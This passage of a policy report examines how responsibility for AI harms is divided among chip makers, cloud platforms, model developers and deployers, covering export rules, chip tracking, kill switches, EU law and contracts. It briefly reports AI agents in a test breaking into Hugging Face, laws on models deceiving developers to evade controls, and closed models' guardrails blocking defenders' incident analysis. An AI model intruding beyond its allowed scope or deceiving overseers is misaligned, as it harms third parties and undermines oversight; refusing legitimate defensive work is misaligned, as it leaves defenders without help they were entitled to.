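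This statement expresses willingness but is not yet a policy. The Straits Times reports no test that a developer would have to fail, no deadline for the conversation, and no customer that Nvidia has cut off on these grounds. 董 paraphrases Huang as saying in September that Nvidia's computing power would never go to systems that people had not helped to evaluate. That sounds like a condition of supply, but a loose one, and neither CNA nor Clubic mentions it. Developers would know what to expect if Nvidia published a more specific rule, such as delaying new orders after a breach until an independent auditor had approved the developer's repairs.

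Nvidia already limits how customers use its products when it has a clear rule to apply. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have broken Nvidia's terms of service by connecting large numbers of gaming GPUs to train AI. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has also stopped selling its licensed H200 chips to China. Nobody has written a comparable rule for "unsafe AI", and that explains Nvidia's caution better than any general inability to judge its customers.

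### "General-purpose" and the long supply chain

High-end data-centre AI chips are a small enough group that a rule could cover them without affecting the other uses Nvidia lists for its chips, such as CT scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that these AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023.

A model developer can also call its product general-purpose, since the same model might summarise records for a hospital and write malicious code for a criminal. Huang is right not to accept this excuse from developers, because they choose how to train their models and can test the results. By the same standard, a chip maker's responsibility should depend on what it knows and controls. It knows little about how its customers train their models, but a lot about who bought its chips and how many they bought.

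Long supply chains make it easy for every company to pass responsibility along. Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*, interviewed 27 AI engineers, many of whom did not see the questions in ethical guidelines as theirs to answer. Because engineers build AI systems from modules made by many different people, each can believe that someone earlier or later in the chain should deal with possible harm. The engineers were not necessarily careless, since modern software is built by dividing work this way.

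*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes a related problem, which it calls the "accountability horizon". A company may know its direct suppliers and customers but lose sight of everyone beyond them. In the hospital example, the chip maker, the cloud platform and the model developer could each truthfully say that they don't know how the final product works.

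The remedy for such ignorance depends on its cause. Nobody could expect a chip maker to understand the hospital's prescribing rules. But a supplier that could identify its customer's largest tenants by asking shouldn't escape responsibility by not asking.

### Refusing a rival

Many of the companies that could refuse service, including Google and Nvidia, also compete with the customers they would be judging. In May 2026, SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models, leased its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. The condition was not in the press release.

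Musk's posts, which Willison reproduces, show that the assessment was informal. He wrote that he had spent a lot of time with senior members of Anthropic's team and was impressed by what they do to keep Claude "good for humanity". He said he would provide computing power to AI companies that were taking the right steps, but did not specify them.

Musk later described the lease as lasting 180 days, after which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. He also said SpaceX might need the capacity back if computing power became very scarce. The condition about humanity adds little after the first six months, because SpaceX could end the lease without giving a reason. If it did, outsiders could not easily tell whether it was worried about Claude, short of computing power or trying to help Grok.

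Huang has raised a similar suspicion about developers, suggesting in July that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage" (Axios, *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, 2026). Axios adds that critics think OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety campaigns could protect their market positions. Suppliers deserve the same suspicion when they cite safety as a reason to refuse a competitor.

The best argument against letting suppliers decide for themselves which developers are unsafe is that it would give them power over their rivals. The argument is weaker when suppliers only carry out a decision that someone else has made under published rules.

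### Clouds as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues develop this second arrangement. They want cloud platforms to act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, in four roles.

| Role | What the cloud platform does | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects AI systems and the infrastructure they run on | Guards the developer's weights against theft |
| Record keeper | Keeps information that helps governments see who is using large amounts of computing | Records who rented 20,000 accelerators, and for how long |
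| Verifier | Checks customers' activities | Compares a developer's reported training run with the computing it used |
| Enforcer | Acts when a customer breaks the rules | Suspends a training run that the law prohibits |

The first two roles are fairly close to what cloud platforms already do to protect their machines and bill their customers. Verification is harder but manageable if the platform checks only the amount and type of computing. Enforcement carries the greatest risk of abuse, so it matters that the platform would apply rules written by a government instead of its own idea of safety.

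Enforcement also has to allow for people who depend on the customer. If a cloud platform closed the developer's whole account, the hospital's chatbot might stop in the middle of a shift. A platform could instead refuse new training runs and leave inference running, unless the model already in use was dangerous. A chip maker can't separate training from inference by withholding a delivery.

The proposal depends on a government that knows what to prohibit and uses the power fairly. It also works badly if developers can move to a country with looser rules, so Heim and colleagues consider international coordination essential.

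### Checking who the customer is

Banks have long had to check customers' identities, and US officials have tried to introduce similar "know your customer" checks for cloud computing. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud platforms verify the identities of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was still not final a year later, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

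Customer checks returned in November 2026, this time to enforce export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can restrict where American accelerators go, but Chinese companies had been using them in other countries' data centres. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from avoiding the controls by renting chips in a third country. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

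A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100, this is roughly 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit is

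12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750. That is less than 1% of what O'Gara and colleagues say a leading developer uses, so the rule also covers many customers that could not train a frontier model. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

The rule gives suppliers a duty that extends past their direct customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters should keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its own customers and their owners. If the data centre can't or won't give enough information, the exporter has to resolve this warning sign before going ahead. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026)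 notes that "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by ignoring the obvious.

This solves part of the problem that Cobbe and colleagues describe, because a chip maker now has to look beyond the company that pays it. But the checks concern nationality and ownership, so a reckless developer in California would pass them. They could also exclude a careful medical company in Shenzhen. To use the same records to enforce safety rules, a government would also have to decide which developers were unsafe, which requires evidence about their models.

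### Checking where the chips are

Customer checks fail if someone moves the chips after the sale. The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to track advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* says chip makers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

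Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) lists several methods the bill allows: inspections, sworn statements from companies, and signals from the chips themselves. Signals are the hardest to evade, and a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that they are also the cheapest method.

A chip can prove roughly where it is by signing and returning a random number, as in attestation, but quickly. A server at a known place measures the time *t* between sending the number and receiving the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no further away than

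*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is about 300,000 kilometres per second.

For example, a chip in Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from a server in Singapore, so its answer would take at least 17 milliseconds. If the answer arrived in 5 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 750 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the answer but not speed it up. However, Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracts the chip's secret key could put it in another device near the server, which would answer in the chip's place. The method therefore depends on the same tamper resistance as attestation.

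The chip industry's public and private views of the bill seem to differ. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

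Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. On 30 November 2026, it announced that non-US cloud companies specialising in AI computing would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can verify a chip's identity and location for government audits. The announcement followed a scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that US authorities are investigating over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* calls the announcement a major policy shift for Huang, who had long lobbied for light controls on exports to China.

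The software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about as many as one leading developer might use for a single model. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers that refuse to install it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia plans to continue physical checks at customers' sites, which should help because a dishonest operator might tamper with software on its own servers.

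Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act as of early December 2026, but its chances were good. Eastland reports that House and Senate leaders had approved attaching it to the final version of the annual defence bill, and that Tim Scott, the last senator whose consent it needed, had agreed. Congress has passed the annual defence bill every year for more than half a century. Like the rule on remote access, the act aims to keep chips away from certain countries, and no one can tell from a chip's location whether a model is safe.

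### Checking what the chips do

Some researchers would also like to verify how data centres use their chips. Scher and Thiergart describe one approach, compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of its work and an inspector checks parts of it, for example by repeating some of the jobs. The data centre then shows that the chips' unexplained time is too short for a prohibited training run.

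Suppose an agreement prohibited training runs of more than 10^26 operations. At 40% of its top speed, an H100 would need about 70 million hours for a run of that size. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year, so its owner would have to account for about 92% of them to show that no prohibited run took place there. Even then, the owner could combine the remaining hours with those of another data centre, so inspectors would need to cover many sites.

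Another approach limits the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. The slow connection would be enough for text requests and answers, which are small, but not for the much larger updates that training requires. The inspector would need to examine the cables and network equipment but not the customer's code, so the hospital's records would stay private.

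Both methods could help enforce a limit on the size of training runs, or confirm that a developer had paused training when it said it would, but neither can show that a model behaves well. According to Scher and Thiergart, most methods of this kind need years of further research, although physical inspections could begin immediately.

### Kill switches and licences

Nvidia's main technical objection is to switches that could disable a chip remotely. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported the company's statement on the subject in August 2025. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argues that any hidden control would help hackers, because whoever discovered it could disable hospitals' equipment as well as a smuggler's servers. A control built into the hardware would also be permanent.

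Nvidia opposes built-in switches and cites the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way for the government to read them. Researchers found basic flaws in the chip, and the government's access made users distrust it. Nvidia accepts tools that customers know about and control, but says a built-in switch is like a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

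This is a strong argument against secret or remotely operated switches. Rowhammer and the container flaws have shown how much damage a mistake in a widely used accelerator can do, and a switch would give attackers another target. But verification does not require remote control. A chip can report its location without accepting a command to shut down, and an inspector can count machines without touching their software. Infobae notes that the Chip Security Act would only locate chips, not disable diverted ones.

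Nvidia's own software also separates tracking from remote control. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* describes Fleet Intelligence as a small program on the customer's server that sends basic information to a service managed by Nvidia, with no remote switch. Tracking still creates a security risk, because a list of where the world's accelerators are would interest spies and thieves. Whoever keeps the list has to protect it.

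Licensing is harder to distinguish from a kill switch. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that would work only while they held a valid cryptographic licence. A chip would stop when its licence ran out, without a shutdown command from the government or chip maker. Foster plans to propose a law next year requiring licences to operate advanced processors, with each chip verifying its licence before connecting.

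Unlike a location check, such a licensing system could stop a developer that kept training illegally. It would also share some of the weaknesses Nvidia describes, since a stolen signing key could authorise prohibited chips and a failure at the licensing office could disable lawful ones. For example, a hospital running a chatbot on its own hardware could lose the service because of an administrative error in another country. If governments ever require licences, they should probably limit them to the very large clusters used for frontier training and allow a long grace period for renewals.

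## What do laws and contracts require of each party?

Several laws already set duties for model developers, cloud platforms and chip makers, mostly for security and reporting. Chip licences and remote switches are still proposals. No single law covers the whole supply chain, so one leak at a hospital could start reporting deadlines under several laws at once.

| Law | Mainly applies to | Dates |
|---|---|---|
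| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Model developers | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, rules on high-risk systems | Companies that supply such systems, and their suppliers | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Model developers | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Model developers | From 1 January 2027 |
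| EU network-security directive (NIS2) | Cloud platforms and hospitals, among others | National laws were due by October 2024 |
| EU data-protection regulation (GDPR) | Anyone who handles personal data | Since May 2018 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software | Reporting since 11 September 2026; the rest from 11 December 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products and components | Products first sold after 9 December 2026 |

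The EU changed some of these dates at short notice through its Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The law postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators hurried it through so that the delay would start before the old deadline of 2 August. That summer, they were still negotiating the same package's proposed amendments to GDPR and NIS2.

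### Model developers

The AI Act's strictest rules for developers cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The EU presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer's main duties, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, are to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model "and the physical infrastructure of the model".

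Article 55 of the EU AI Act makes the developer responsible for protecting the infrastructure its model runs on, even when it rents the machines. The developer therefore has to get this protection through its contract with the cloud platform. If the platform fails to provide it, the European Commission can take action against the developer, which then has to bring its own claim against the platform.

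Article 55 doesn't define "adequate". Until a harmonised standard exists, developers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers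 72 hours to report. Illinois's SB 315 also covers security and reporting.

These state laws are of little use to a hospital whose records have leaked. SB 53 counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, and doesn't count a leak of patient data. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. The intrusion into Hugging Face is debatable because OpenAI's agents were in a test, but the test wasn't designed to make them attack another company.

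### Cloud platforms

A cloud platform's main security duties in the EU come from NIS2, which applies to medium-sized and larger cloud companies. The Cyber Resilience Act, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), confirms that NIS2 covers rented machines, managed platforms and finished software. Companies covered by NIS2 must manage their security risks, including those from suppliers. They must also send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report a month later.

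The EU's detailed NIS2 rules for cloud companies require them to install security updates within a "reasonable time", with no fixed number of days. A month might be reasonable for a minor flaw, but hardly for a driver flaw that exposes other tenants' memory and for which someone has published a working attack.

GDPR adds duties wherever the machines hold personal data. The controller decides why and how to use the data, and processors handle it on the controller's behalf. The hospital is normally the controller. The software company is its processor, and the model developer and cloud platform are further processors. All of them must keep the data secure. A chip maker that has sold an accelerator doesn't handle the data on anyone's behalf, so it is normally neither a controller nor a processor.

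If the cloud platform fails to meet its data-protection duties, the software company remains fully liable to the hospital for that failure, even though it does not operate the server.

### Chip makers

The Cyber Resilience Act fills part of the gap that the voluntary frameworks leave. It covers hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), which is informal staff guidance, lists integrated circuits, firmware and drivers as examples, so an accelerator and its driver should both be covered.

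For products that reach the EU market from 11 December 2027, the manufacturer has to:

- sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings;
- protect data against unauthorised reading or changes, and report corruption;
- fix vulnerabilities without delay, with free security updates;
- support the product for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time;
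- keep each update available for at least ten years;
- tell buyers the month and year in which support ends.

Several of these duties affect problems that chip makers have so far been free to handle as they chose. The rule on default settings could make it difficult for a chip maker to supply a card with error correction turned off if it expects strangers to share the card. Manufacturers must also tell users about foreseeable circumstances that may create a significant security risk. A chip maker that sells confidential computing as protection from the cloud platform would probably have to warn customers that it doesn't protect against a technician who tampers with the memory.

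Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises European Commission guidance, adopted on 27 July 2026, under which cost alone doesn't justify leaving a risk in place. Manufacturers have to judge risks against the level of security the Act requires, not against their own risk tolerance or commercial strategy. If the available measures can't reduce a risk enough, they may have to change the product's design or intended purpose. The guidance isn't binding, and a court could read the Act differently.

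The main weakness of these requirements is that they don't cover accelerators that a chip maker puts on the EU market before 11 December 2027, unless someone substantially modifies them later. Many of the chips in today's data centres will therefore never come under the five-year rule. For those chips, the chip maker's duty under the act is to report.

### Which chips get the stricter checks?

The act lists some products as "important", and their makers face stricter procedures for proving compliance. The list includes microprocessors and custom chips "with security-related functionalities". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) defines these categories, but the definitions don't name GPUs or AI accelerators.

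A Google TPU looks like a custom chip, because Google designed it for a specific kind of calculation. An Nvidia GPU is harder to classify, because the definition of a microprocessor refers to "central processing functions", which a GPU doesn't perform in the ordinary sense. Both kinds of chip may have features that the definitions mention, such as secure key storage or a trusted execution environment. But a product's category depends on its core function, and a chip maker could argue that an accelerator's core function is arithmetic. Tamper-resistant microprocessors belong to a higher class, which today's accelerators probably don't reach.

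The security requirements are the same whether or not a product is on the list. The category affects only how the manufacturer proves that it complies. An ordinary product needs just a self-assessment, so a chip maker that avoids the list gains only a simpler way to prove compliance.

Whether the EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to a chip may depend more on who owns it than on what type it is. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, summarises the Commission's FAQs as saying that a product made exclusively for the maker's own use doesn't count as placed on the market. If Google uses a TPU only in its own data centres, the act may not apply to that TPU, even if Google's cloud customers run models on it. Amazon could be in the same position with Trainium. NIS2 would still cover both companies as cloud platforms, but it doesn't set a five-year support period for their chips. Nvidia has the act's product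 duties because it sells its chips to others.

Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which had the flaw that let Wiz take over a host machine, is open source and free. According to Orrick, free software can still count as commercial if it helps its maker earn money from other products. The toolkit probably meets this test because it makes Nvidia's GPUs usable in containers. The highest class of important products includes "container runtime systems", but the toolkit extends such a system and may not be one itself.

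### When a chip maker has to report

The reporting duty is the first part of the act to affect chip makers. It began on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026) and also covers older products. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to warn the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, 72 hours to send details, and up to 14 days after a fix or workaround is available to send a final report. It must also inform affected users and tell them how to protect themselves.

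The duty applies only to actively exploited flaws, which means there must be reliable evidence that a malicious actor used the flaw without the system owner's permission. When Wiz demonstrated its attack on the Container Toolkit in May 2025, nobody had reported a real attack using the flaw. The same events today wouldn't start the 24-hour deadline, so cloud platforms could again wait up to two months for a public warning. After December 2027, Nvidia would at least have to fix such a flaw "without delay" in products that the full act covers.

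A component's maker and the final product's maker may both have to report a flaw in the component, according to the Commission's FAQs as cited in Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act, CRA Product Security and CE Marking Reporting Obligations*, a software vendor's guide. For example, if attackers exploited a GPU flaw in the hospital's self-contained AI appliance, both Nvidia and the appliance's manufacturer could have to report it by a deadline. The appliance's manufacturer must also choose components carefully, tell the component's maker about flaws it finds, and deal with those flaws in its own product.

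For breaches of the main requirements or the reporting duty, the act sets the highest possible fine at

maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 2.5% × worldwide annual turnover

For companies with a turnover above €600 million, the maximum fine is 2.5% of turnover. A chip maker with a turnover of €200 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €5 billion. Fines of that size could be a serious deterrent, but national authorities have not yet shown how they will use them.

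### Suppliers of components

Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools, services and components to agree in writing on the information and technical help that the provider needs. For example, a model developer might have to tell a hospital software company about known weaknesses and give notice before changing the model. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

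It is doubtful whether a rented accelerator is a "component" of the hospital's chatbot, because the provision seems to have been written for models, data and software tools. A cloud platform that hosts the model is more clearly supplying a service than a chip maker is. Article 25 belongs to the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed, so the question isn't urgent. A chatbot that qualifies as a medical device may not have to comply until August 2028.

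Under Article 25, a hospital, for example, takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. The same can happen if the hospital starts using a general chatbot, which its supplier sold for office work, to choose treatments.

The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The person still has to show that a defect caused damage, although a court can presume some of this when the technology makes proof too difficult. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and neither can use a contract to escape liability to the injured person.

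If a fault in a chip maker's compiler changes a chatbot's answer and a patient takes a harmful dose as a result, the patient could claim against the software company and possibly against the model developer and the chip maker. The chip maker might reply that its compiler was a general tool, not a component of the chatbot. The patient would also have to find the fault, which took Anthropic's own engineers weeks in a similar case.

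The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss or corruption of private data, but not a breach of privacy on its own. Patients whose records leak would usually rely on GDPR instead.

### What standard contracts give and withhold

Companies usually promise much less in their standard terms than their sales material suggests. The terms that Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic had published by 2025 are examples, though large customers negotiate their own terms and companies often revise their standard ones.

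| Contract | What the customer gets | Limits on liability | Restrictions on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's licence for the CUDA toolkit | The right to use the tools | Supplied "as is", with total liability capped at $10 | Nvidia has not tested the tools for critical uses, including medical ones, so the customer must |
| AWS Customer Agreement | Reasonable security measures, and defence against claims that AWS services infringe intellectual property | Supplied "as is", with liability generally capped at 12 months' fees for the service concerned | The customer must configure its services properly and protect its own content |
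| Anthropic's commercial terms | No training on the customer's content, and defence against intellectual-property claims | Supplied "as is", with liability generally capped at 12 months' fees | The customer may not use the service to build a competing model |

The indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) mostly concern copyright and patents. They are useful to a publisher but not to a hospital, whose worst losses would come from leaked records or a wrong dose. The restriction on critical uses matters more to the hospital. A software company that builds a dosing tool with CUDA is responsible for testing whether CUDA's tools are suitable.

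A $10 cap is defensible for software that Nvidia provides to millions of users without a separate charge, because a company that accepted unlimited liability for every program people built with its tools could hardly offer them. But the customer pays for the accelerator, which is of little use without this software. Hardware contracts and warranties are separate from the licence, so a cloud platform that buys thousands of accelerators may have negotiated better protection, though those contracts are rarely public.

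Caps based on fees can also be far lower than the losses from a leak. Suppose the software company pays the model developer €50,000 a year, and the leak costs the hospital and its patients €3 million. With a cap of 12 months' fees, the software company could recover less than 2% of the loss from the developer. Small suppliers are most exposed because they have little power to negotiate a higher cap.

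### A leak through an unpatched driver

Suppose all of this happens in the EU in early 2027. The chip maker publishes a fix for a driver flaw, and the cloud platform waits six weeks to install it. In the fifth week, another tenant uses the flaw to copy the hospital's patient records from an accelerator's memory.

| Party | What it must report | Deadline after it becomes aware |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The exploited flaw, to the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency; also to affected users | 24 hours for the authorities, then 72 hours for details |
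| Cloud platform | A significant incident, under NIS2; the data breach, to the model developer | 24 hours and 72 hours under NIS2; without undue delay to the developer |
| Model developer | The breach, to the software company | Without undue delay |
| Software company | The breach, to the hospital | Without undue delay |
| Hospital | The breach, to the data-protection authority, and to patients if the risk to them is high; perhaps also a NIS2 incident | 72 hours for the authority; without undue delay for patients |

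News of the leak reaches the hospital through three other companies. If each notice takes two days, the hospital learns of the leak after six days and has until the ninth day to tell the authority. A contract that required the cloud platform to tell the hospital directly would save most of this time. The model developer probably wouldn't also have to report a serious incident under the AI Act, because the model did not malfunction.

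The cloud platform is the most likely to be fined. It had a fix but left the machine exposed, which looks like a security failure under both NIS2 and GDPR. The hospital and the other processors could also face questions about how carefully they chose their suppliers, though some countries don't fine public hospitals. The chip maker could be fined for reporting late, but the act's other requirements don't apply to its old driver and chip. Even for a newer product, the chip maker would have a good defence if its fix worked, because the European Union law is written on the assumption that the user has installed the necessary security updates.

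Patients could claim compensation under GDPR from the hospital, the software company, the model developer or the cloud platform. Each is liable for the whole damage unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event, so patients don't need to work out which company was slow. The company that pays can recover a share from the others involved. The EU's highest court has accepted that fear of misuse can count as damage, even if no criminal has used the data.

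Patients would find it much harder to sue the chip maker. GDPR doesn't normally give them a claim against it, and the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover a loss of privacy alone. They would have to rely on national negligence law and explain why the chip maker should pay for a flaw it had already fixed. Their case would be stronger if the chip maker had known about the flaw for months without disclosing it.

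The contracts then affect who finally pays. Liability caps between companies don't bind the patients, but they can limit what the hospital recovers from the software company and what the software company recovers from its own suppliers. The cloud platform might pay only the equivalent of a year's fees, even though it caused most of the delay. Before signing, the hospital should ask for a higher liability cap for data breaches, or for proof that the software company has insurance.

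### Air Canada and the suppliers further up

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistakes also made the deployer pay. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket, which contradicted the airline's policy. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided the case in February 2024. The airline had to pay $812.02, according to CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, which mistakenly attributes the decision to a court.

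Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told the passenger. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The correct policy appeared on another page, but this didn't excuse the airline, because the passenger had no reason to doubt one part of the website more than another.

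A hospital that puts a chatbot on its website should expect the same argument from patients. But the ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a wrong statement about a refund, not a medical injury. The passenger sued only the airline, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether the chatbot's supplier was at fault.

No court appears to have given a final judgment on whether a chip maker or cloud platform is liable for harm done by a customer's AI model. In the closest case, a Florida mother sued Google and the chatbot company Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She argued that Google had contributed to the technology behind the chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed several claims to continue, including the claim that Google was liable as a component maker.

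At that stage the judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true, so the decision didn't establish that Google had done anything wrong. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the claim went to trial. Google was allegedly much more involved in the product than a company that only sells chips or rents out machines would be. Such a company would have a stronger defence, but no judge has yet had to rule on that defence.

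## Can industry collaboration and outside evaluation close the gaps?

Until courts settle how far a chip maker or cloud platform is liable for a customer's model, the division of responsibility depends largely on what the companies agree among themselves and whether outsiders can check it. Five industry efforts matter most for the hospital's supply chain.

| Body or project | Who takes part | What it has produced | What binds participants |
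|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI | Chip makers, clouds and developers; the sponsors at its 2024 launch included Nvidia, Intel, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic | Guidance, including the five-layer responsibility framework | Nothing in the guidance itself |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | About 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Intel, Microsoft, Amazon and Hugging Face | Open-source security tools | No published duties |
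| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as of 2025 | Technical reports and an agreement to share information | Entry criteria and three years of funding |
| Caliptra | AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started it | An open design for a chip's root of trust | Nothing, unless a buyer requires it |
| S.A.F.E. | Device makers, security reviewers and large buyers | Public reports on firmware | Nothing, unless a buyer requires it |

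### Shared guidance and shared tools

The Coalition for Secure AI has the most useful mix of members, because chip makers, cloud platforms and developers all sponsor it. Between September 2025 and May 2026, it published six pieces of guidance, on subjects such as incident response and the identities of agents (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026). One explains how a developer can sign a model's weights file and the records that describe it, so that an inference host can check the signature before loading the file. This would reveal whether someone had altered the hospital's model on its way to the host, but it would not stop the host from compressing the model afterwards.

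The Cloud Security Alliance has joined the Coalition's technical steering committee, along with the AI Alliance and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. The Coalition hopes this will align the groups' work. That would help a hospital's lawyer, for example, because the Cloud Security Alliance and the Coalition disagree about who is responsible for a highly autonomous agent.

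Nvidia and its partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Raj noted in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the founders. The longer list in Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* also omits them but includes JFrog, whose software the agents had exploited.

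Members contribute tools, some of which already existed. Hugging Face contributes Safetensors, a file format for model weights that cannot run code when someone opens the file. Some older formats can, which is one way to hide an attack inside a model. HPE contributes to a system that gives each agent an identity other programs can verify cryptographically.

The Alliance also argues for open models. When Hugging Face investigated the intrusion, closed AI tools blocked part of its analysis because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines to examine more than 17,000 actions. Guardrails can hinder defenders, and victims should not have to discover this during an attack. But developers could also solve the problem by giving verified defenders less restricted versions of closed models. Nvidia uses the incident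 to urge governments not to impose blanket restrictions on open models. Many of its customers run these models on its chips, so the Alliance is partly a lobbying effort.

### What the largest developers share

The Frontier Model Forum is smaller and has stricter rules for joining. According to its *Membership* page, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and publicly acknowledge the risks. It must also provide evidence that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and commit to funding the Forum for at least three years. The published criteria don't include a penalty for a member that stops meeting them.

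In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories: flaws in models and their safeguards, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities. If one developer found a phrase that made chatbots reveal patient records, it could warn five competitors. The Forum's *Progress Update* confirms that the agreement is voluntary, so the developer wouldn't have to warn them.

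The agreement also leaves out important parts of the supply chain. A memory flaw that exposed weights might count as a threat to a model, but Nvidia, the chip maker best placed to explain it, was not a member in 2025. Hospitals and their software suppliers are not members either. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked sharing information and incidents second in importance among their priorities. They wanted a trusted system connecting AI labs, the rest of industry and governments, so they evidently thought existing arrangements were inadequate.

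### A common root of trust

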